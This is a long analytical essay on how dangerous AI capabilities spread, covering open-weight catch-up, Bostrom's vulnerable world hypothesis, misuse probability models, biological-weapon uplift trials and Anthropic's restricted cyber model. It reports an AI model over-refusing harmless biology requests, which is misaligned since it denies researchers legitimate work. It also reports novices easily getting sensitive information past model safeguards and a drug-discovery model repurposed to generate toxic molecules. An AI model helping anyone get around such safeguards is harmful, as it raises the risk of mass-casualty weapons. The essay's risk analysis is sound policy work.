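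Theft can end the private period early. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups among those who might steal a leading company's weights. The thief gets the full model with no lag. But theft doesn't necessarily spread a capability widely. When somebody leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, anyone could download them, whereas a government that stole a frontier model would have good reasons to keep it secret. The number of holders might rise only from one to two, which would weaken the first owner's monopoly without giving the public access.

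Finally, developers can work out the same methods independently, which is easier once they know that something is possible. Employees also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Companies have tried to slow the spread of methods by publishing less. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected such secrecy to widen the leaders' advantage, because improvements in efficiency would no longer reach everyone equally.

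One comparison suggests that secrecy has not stopped competitors from catching up quickly. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI had released less than seven months earlier. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took about 1/86 as much compute to train. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and some of K2.5's score may come from training aimed at tests. But an 86-fold reduction in seven months is far larger than the historical trend in efficiency implies. Either xAI used compute unusually inefficiently to train Grok 4, or Moonshot benefited from something besides general progress, such as distillation or better methods of its own.

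### What could end the catch-up

Rising spending by the leaders could leave open developers behind. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. This money also pays for serving customers, so training budgets have not necessarily grown as fast.

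As a rough estimate from the formula above, the lag grows by about seven months a year if efficiency improves tenfold a year and the leader's training budget quadruples annually while a follower's stays the same. If the follower's budget also quadruples, the lag doesn't change. Whether the lag grows therefore depends largely on whether anyone will keep paying for ever larger models that competitors can use for free.

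Chip controls could have a similar effect, especially since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. So far the lag has remained short despite China's shortage of advanced chips. It may grow if the best methods come to need much more compute, for instance because companies use large numbers of AI systems to do research.

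The developers might also close their models. Meta did much to establish open-weight models with its Llama series, but Epoch lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's service. Epoch lists Qwen 3.6 Plus from Alibaba, another major publisher of open weights, the same way. The more a model costs to train, the stronger a company's reason to close it, because anyone can host an open-weight model and take some of the income.

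Mozilla reported in September 2026 that a major American laboratory had resumed releasing open weights, and that the US government had debated banning them but decided against it. But American releases would not yet fully replace Chinese ones. Raschka calculates that on 3 December 2026, Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, open models' lag would roughly double at first, then depend on how much American companies spent on models they give away.

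Even if every developer kept the weights of its future models private, the copies already released would remain, and they could become more dangerous. Toner warns that somebody may discover a technique that suddenly makes these models much better at hacking. An assessment of what today's open-weight models can do may therefore underestimate what people will eventually be able to do with them.

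## The danger of destructive power in many hands

If people keep copying a dangerous capability, the outcome depends on how much damage a single user can do by misusing it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn a black ball yet to luck rather than careful policy.

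Bostrom uses nuclear weapons as an example of luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb later turned out to need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard has to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but explaining it spreads the secret. If the government closes physics departments, the banned researchers wonder why, and some of them work it out. Officials can confiscate glass and batteries, but people hide them. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects attackers to destroy many cities and governments to respond with constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down entirely.

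### The hypothesis and its types

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of the population.

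The semi-anarchic default condition is Bostrom's description of the present world order, and it has three features:

- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
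- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He then distinguishes four types of vulnerability. All except Type 0 assume that the semi-anarchic default condition continues.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely | Easy nukes |
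| 2a | Powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation | Much more severe global warming |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, so that discovering it leads by default to accidental devastation | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

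Spreading a weapon to more people mainly increases the Type 1 danger. The Type 2a danger requires only two holders. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. So a weapon that stays with a few owners can still be extremely dangerous if they have reasons to use it.

The more harm a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still count as Type 1. Bostrom imagines a world where a team of five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. He leaves open whether any such technology is possible, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none is.

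### The argument from diffusion

Many people who worry about the spread of AI think it could create a Type 1 vulnerability. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, for example, Kyle Chan warns that small groups without expertise, or even individuals, may gain abilities that only advanced militaries and other large state organisations used to have. The general argument is:

1. AI will make some means of killing large numbers of people cheap enough for many to acquire.
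2. Some of those people will want to use it.
3. Defences will not stop every attempt.
4. Therefore, as the capability spreads, a catastrophe becomes likely.

The conclusion doesn't follow without numbers. If only one holder in a billion wanted to attack and defences stopped nearly every attempt, the three premises would be true and a catastrophe could still be unlikely.

Suppose that each of *N* people holding a weapon has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one particular holder does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

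1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the risk looks like this:

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years | Time until the chance reaches 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 69 years |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% | 8 months |

One in a thousand is only an illustration. It would be far too high for the general public, since it would mean about eight million mass killers a year. But even a much lower rate is dangerous if there are many holders. The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, counted about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers involving genetic techniques in eight years. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending plague, the risk would reach 50 per cent in 3.8 years, according to *On the Unimportance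 of Superintelligence* (2021). With 2,755 holders it would take 251 years. Nobody knows whether one in a million is close to the true rate, and Sotos says that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms. The calculation isn't a forecast, but it shows how much the risk depends on *N* and *p*.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Holders may not act independently. Suppose that the 1,000 holders belong to ten groups of 100, and that either everyone in a group attacks or nobody does. The chance of any attack in a year falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent, but an attack means 100 attacks at once. Such grouping is much safer if a single attack would end civilisation, but it may be more dangerous if each attack destroys one city, because a hundred together could overwhelm the emergency services. Imitation is worse because it adds attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Bostrom expects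 that the idea of using an easily made nuclear weapon would occur to many more people once somebody had done it.

Holders also have different motives, so some are more likely to use the weapon than others. Sotos points out that this variation raises the overall risk for a given average probability of use. If 999 people would never use the weapon and one certainly will, the average is still one in a thousand, but a catastrophe is certain. Someone who acquires the weapon in order to use it could easily be that one person.

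Uncertainty about the average has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no holder would ever attack, and a 10 per cent chance that every holder has a one-in-a-hundred chance of attacking each year. The average is again one in a thousand. With ten holders, the risk of an attack is still about 1 per cent a year, but with 1,000 it is 10 per cent instead of 63. We know very little about how many people would use such a weapon, so the table overstates how confident anyone should be of disaster.

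Most attempts may fail. If only one in a hundred succeeds, and each of 1,000 holders has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year, the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 per cent a year. With 100,000 holders, it would return to 63 per cent. AI could increase both the number of holders and their success rate, because a model that gives more people the instructions may also help them correct their mistakes.

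The result also depends on what we count as a catastrophe. Sotos cites a 2013 model by Cooper in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. Cooper found that extinction would take 8,000 years on average. But his assumptions imply about a thousand attacks a year at the start, so nearly everybody would die almost immediately. Humanity would last so long only because a tiny population contains very few attackers.

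### How many would try

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more harm, which is the trend behind the whole argument. In a reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking. He also worries that extreme but very unlikely scenarios lead to bad policy. The missing data is a weakness in the argument, but it is little evidence about a capability that nobody has had before. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

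Once a capability exists, a single developer can spread it. If enough people can each take an unwise step alone, one of them probably will, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom and others call this the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers could each build a dangerous model, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing the weights, the chance of at least one release would be 65 per cent.

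The record of terrorism suggests that few groups have both the desire and the ability to kill on a huge scale. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) notes that al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has never shown a serious ability to use them. No one has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation either. Terrorists tend to prefer weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to use, such as knives and vehicles. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

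I find this evidence more persuasive about the next few years than about a world in which the argument's first premise has come true.

Terrorists have chosen knives and vehicles while weapons of mass destruction were difficult to make. If AI made a biological weapon as cheap and reliable as a van, they might choose it for the same reasons. Many groups would still have reasons not to use one, since a pandemic would kill their own supporters and win them no concessions.

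A few groups would not refuse. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and tried to make biological weapons, but *AI and Cheap Weapons* reports that its attempts failed because members did not understand the agents well enough. The nerve agent they released in the Tokyo subway was too impure to kill on a large scale. The article claims that technical help would have made the cult's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal. That claim is too confident, because advice can't replace all hands-on skill. But the cult lacked expertise more than money, and AI might provide expertise, so later groups may fail less often.

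Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He gives no survey or count to support this figure. At exactly one in a million, 10,000 randomly chosen holders would probably include none, while ten million would include about ten. He also thinks that halving the residual might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation with a new weapon could be anywhere from one to thousands.

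Deterrence would stop some people who might otherwise use such a weapon for extortion or revenge, but not someone who is willing to die. Bostrom therefore considers it inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if the police were certain to catch every attacker. It is also hard to catch attackers beforehand. Michael O'Hanlon writes in the Brookings collection that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make weapons easier to control. Bostrom's remedies are far more intensive surveillance and stronger global governance.

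Overestimating the danger also does harm. Glazzard and colleagues point out that fear of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction was a major part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. But according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), leading AI developers and the risk-assessment teams at British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible possibility.

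### The offence-defence balance

Defenders can use AI as well. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, and researchers often measure it by how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, the ratio is 3 to 1. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it. If both sides double their budgets, the defender can finish the wall and may become much safer.

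They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains *V* hidden flaws, of which an attacker finds *A* and a defender finds *D*, both at random. The attacker can exploit only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

*A* × (*V* − *D*) ÷ *V*

If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker has about 9 left to exploit. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, even when both sides have the same tools.

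The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI systems, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. New code helps the attacker, and defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, although somebody still has to install the fix.

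Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions that together produce this shift from offence to defence. Attackers must be able to exploit gaps while spending is low. An attack on a fully protected point must fail, and the defender must eventually be able to protect every point. An attack that fails at every point must also fail overall.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because a ship can't surround itself with interceptors that leave no gaps. Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each missile, 90 per cent of interceptors work, and every missile that gets through hits. Ten missiles produce one hit on average, and 1,000 produce 100, even though the defender has fired a hundred times as many interceptors. Similarly, if a defence stops a fixed share of terrorist attempts, more attacks will succeed as the number of attempts grows.

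### Why software is easier to defend than bodies

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least after the maker has had time to fix it. One reason is that a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, and the internet can deliver it automatically to every copy of the program. They warn against assuming that the same is true in other fields. A vaccine can take far longer to develop than a patch, and there is still none for HIV, decades after the virus was discovered. Knowing how to make a weapon also may not help anyone defend against it, just as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

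Even when a medical defence is possible, it has to reach people in time. Sotos notes that unless people are already immune, somebody must detect the attack, identify the pathogen, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses, and give them to people before the disease takes hold. AI might greatly speed up vaccine design, but it would do less to speed up injecting billions of people.

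Pathogens also make it difficult for defenders to cover every point. A vaccine against one pathogen may not protect against another, and an attacker can choose one that has no defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so their result about software gives no reason to expect that defenders will eventually win in biology. Cleaner indoor air might come closer to covering every point, because it protects against many airborne pathogens without anyone having to identify them first.

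Some software is hard to defend too. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that attackers will have the advantage against old, poorly patched systems that essential services depend on. A power company may not be able to replace such a system quickly, even after someone finds a flaw in it. But once engineers have written a fix, other companies with the same system can copy it at almost no cost, unlike a vaccine, which requires a new dose for each person.

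## Biological weapons

Someone who gets good advice from an AI about making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, materials, practice and a way to expose people to it. Governments and companies can try to stop an attack at five stages, and AI helps attackers much more at some than at others.

| Stage | What an attacker needs | How much AI helps | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An understanding of dangerous agents and of how scientists work with them | A lot | Safeguards on models |
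| Design | A new or altered agent, if a known one won't do | Increasingly, though mainly experts | Vetting the users of the strongest models |
| Materials | Equipment, supplies and biological material | Little | Suppliers' checks on customers and orders |
| Laboratory skill | The ability to do the work by hand and notice mistakes | Somewhat | The time it takes to learn |
| Release | A way to expose people | Little | Detection, protective equipment and vaccines |

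An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. If the chance of success is 50 per cent at each of the five stages, and the stages are independent, the chance of completing them all is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 90 per cent at the knowledge and design stages, the overall chance rises to about 10 per cent. If suppliers' checks then cut the chance of getting the materials from 50 per cent to 5, the overall chance falls to about 1 per cent. Real stages are not independent, since a trained biologist will do better at several of them, and attackers can try again after a failure. But the example shows how AI could make attacks much more likely to succeed without helping at every stage, and how a strong barrier at one stage could offset this.

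### Tests of knowledge

AI has advanced furthest at the knowledge stage. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

A high score doesn't show that a novice could use the knowledge, because a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Researchers therefore also measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other available resources. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use AI models and others only the internet. The novices with AI were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. On several tests they did better than trained experts, according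 to Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and university researchers. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The critical review *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. It also objects that nobody in the study used laboratory equipment. Both criticisms are fair, but they don't undermine the finding that AI helps novices a great deal with the part of the work done on a computer.

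### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

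The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the task of keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

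So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, and so had others. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. On average, respondents predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concludes that AI probably had no large effect, but that there were signs of a modest one.

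The trial's participants had an easier task than an attacker would in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy supplies or combine the tasks into one project. But they couldn't study at home, get help from other people or continue after eight weeks, as a determined attacker could. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn manual work better by watching it than by reading a chatbot's instructions.

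### How much of a barrier is inexperience?

Some people took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge, the know-how gained only through practice, will keep novices from making biological weapons. Two SecureBio articles from late 2026 challenge that conclusion.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task, so manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had followed a plan that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate at the manual part was 41 per cent, not 21. Many of the others had acted on wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several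 of these mistakes. The 41 per cent may overestimate how often everyone would succeed with a sound plan, because the people who made one were perhaps more able to begin with. The finding still makes the trial much less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice faster than novices can acquire skill.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” covers very different skills, and that causing harm requires mostly the easier ones. People learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that thousands of school and university students enter a genetic engineering competition every year.

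The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But about 94 per cent of participants failed to finish the core tasks with up to 156 hours of laboratory time, even though they did not face several real-world obstacles. Inexperience probably stops most people for a few months, a weaker barrier than the trial's main result suggests.

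The trial is also dated, because most participants' AI help came from systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now far behind the frontier. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, so anyone can now download a model that does better than these systems on general tests. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025, but only a new trial could measure how much a novice would gain from the models of December 2026.

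### Where Anthropic places its models

Anthropic uses two thresholds to decide how dangerous a model's biological and chemical abilities are. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

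In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons, so it added stronger safeguards, according to its *System card* (2025). By 2026 there was little doubt about the lower capability threshold, CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not those of the higher threshold, CB-2.

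The higher threshold, CB-2, has been harder to judge. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June, it decided that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company updated its definition of the threshold in August, so its judgments from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

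Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on a research problem about viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model relied on papers that were only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. But the model saved a lot of time. Graders thought that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without it, compared with 8.4 days to reproduce work done with Opus 5.5.

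Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but doubts that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He also wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed the threshold. This matters because Anthropic both sells the model and decides whether it is too dangerous to sell without restrictions.

Anthropic's safeguards also hinder legitimate science. Claude Fable 5 had been refusing too many harmless biology requests, so in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number that the model blocked by about 85 per cent. It still blocked sensitive work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Biomedical organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Mythos instead.

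*Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) points out that such controls don't work on a model that people run on their own machines.

### Novices, skilled individuals and states

Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the cult had laboratories and trained scientists. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but they used a harmless strain from an animal vaccine, and nobody is known to have caught the disease. The cult struggled both to produce biological agents and to spread them.

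In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, one insider with training and access to materials did more harm with a biological agent than Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy cult, did in years of trying.

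States have the most expertise and can hide large programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors comparable to the IAEA's, and Western intelligence agencies failed to identify the Soviet Union's large secret programme. Even so, no more than eight states are known to have had programmes at any one time between 1915 and 2015. The weapons are hard to aim, and a contagious one could spread back to the country that used it.

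Novices gain the most from AI on computer tests because they start with so little, but in mid-2025 those gains brought them little success in the laboratory. States already employ the experts that a model would replace. AI is therefore likely to cause the first dangerous increase in ability among people between these two groups, such as a trained biologist who has laboratory access but lacks knowledge of a neighbouring field. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of worrying research that Anthropic found among Claude users, all involving scientists. These cases are only weak support, because a company will notice detailed technical requests more easily than vague ones.

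Novices could still become the larger danger later, because there are many more of them. In a hypothetical example, if AI raises the success rate of ten skilled attackers from 20 to 60 per cent, it adds four successful attacks. If it raises the success rate of 10,000 novices from zero to 0.1 per cent, it adds ten successful attacks.

The best response also depends on the attacker. According to a policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly won't stop a state, which has to be deterred instead.

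### Specialised models and missing data

Besides chatbots, the AI systems that matter here include models trained on genetic sequences, protein structures or chemical data. Scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to design new ones. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. It produced 40,000 in six hours. These were candidates for chemical weapons, not pathogens, and they existed only as a list. Drug companies generate huge numbers of drug candidates in the same way and find that very few are usable.

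Specialised models, which often need little compute, mainly help at the design stage, so experts benefit most. Specialised and general models are also merging. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer biology system that makes significantly fewer errors than general models when analysing sequences and planning experiments.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by excluding certain material from its training. This appeals most to those who release weights, because users can remove a safeguard but can't recover knowledge the model never had. According to Mowshowitz's review of an earlier Anthropic model, *Claude Opus 5*, the model was weaker on biological threats partly because the company had avoided relevant training, though it matched the company's best models on many other tests. The gap didn't last, as its successor, Opus 5.5, differed only modestly from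 Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's tests of biological and chemical risk.

Even when data is removed, a user could supply the missing documents or train the model further, and a model that reasons well may work out some of what it never read. Removing the data also makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have studied modular training, in which developers broadly try to confine sensitive knowledge to a part of the model that they can leave out. If it works, vetted scientists could have the full model while everyone else downloads a version without that part.

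### Does biology favour attackers?

In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, worried that sufficiently capable models could let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons with widely available materials. Defending against them would take years, he argued, even in a best case like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. He was replying to a letter that technology companies had signed in support of open-weight models, and he rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. Anthropic sells closed models, but Amodei opposes a ban on open ones and says that testing before release should settle the question.

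His argument is strongest for vaccines. Companies had an authorised Covid-19 vaccine within a year of the virus's discovery, but it took much longer to vaccinate most of the world.

The reply is that defenders have other options, several of which they can prepare before an attack. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This blocks the materials stage however good the attacker's AI is, but only if nearly all suppliers do it, and a new design may not resemble any known dangerous sequence. Gounder reports that gaps remain in screening and in the American rules on risky research.

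Earlier detection can also help. If cases double every three days, an outbreak that health officials notice 30 days sooner is about a thousand times smaller when they start to respond. AI may help with detection too. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) says AI is already changing how public health workers build disease surveillance systems.

Protective equipment such as masks and air filters can end an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, an outbreak shrinks once protection prevents more than 1 − 1/*R* of those infections. For *R* = 3 that is two-thirds, and for *R* = 10 it is 90 per cent. But enough people must use the equipment, including the workers who supply food, water and electricity.

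These measures weaken Amodei's argument but don't refute it. He is probably right that attackers have the advantage if defenders start work on a vaccine only after an attack. The advantage would be much smaller if governments had already required screening and stockpiled equipment, and whether they do so depends more on politics than on biology.

Experts disagree about how safe we are now. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10 per cent, even with practical countermeasures. But the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, which a cyberattack could cause without killing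 anyone, so the estimate is weak evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

### Applying the six tests

The tests drawn from nuclear weapons, encryption and dynamite mostly suggest that biological weapons will be hard to keep in a few hands.

| Test | Biological weapons | Which way it leans |
|---|---|---|
| Rare physical input | Nothing as scarce as enriched uranium, though suppliers can check DNA orders | Towards spread |
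| Detectable production | Hard to tell from ordinary biology | Towards spread |
| Fall in cost | Fast for AI advice and for reading and making DNA | Towards spread |
| Copying | Files copy freely, and pathogens reproduce themselves | Towards spread |
| Hands-on skill | Still stops most novices | Towards few holders |
| Scale or reach | One release of a contagious agent could reach the whole world | A small group could do as much harm as a large one |

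Wide access is therefore a greater worry here than concentrated ownership. A pandemic is of little use to someone who wants to govern people, although it might be useful to a state that had secretly vaccinated its own population.

The need for hands-on skill is the main thing keeping these weapons rare, and that need may not last. Hong and colleagues mention that better interfaces and automated laboratory equipment could make AI more useful to novices than it was in their trial. If a customer could send instructions to an automated laboratory and have machines do the work, manual skill would matter much less. Preventing misuse would then depend heavily on whether the laboratory's owner checked who the customer was and what the work was for.

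## Cyberattack tools and withheld findings

A biological attack needs a laboratory, but a cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an AI that is good enough at programming can do most of the work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had such a model and would not release it to the public. That decision began a real test of how long a dangerous capability can stay with a few holders.

### Project Glasswing

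Claude Mythos Preview's skill at programming also made it good at finding security flaws and writing programs that exploit them, though Anthropic had not built the model specifically for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in a widely used video program, even though automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

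Mythos Preview's advantage was greatest at turning flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this ability, and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a digital fingerprint of the details, so it could later prove what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime.

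Few hospitals or water companies write their own software, so most could benefit only when their suppliers issued fixes and they installed them.

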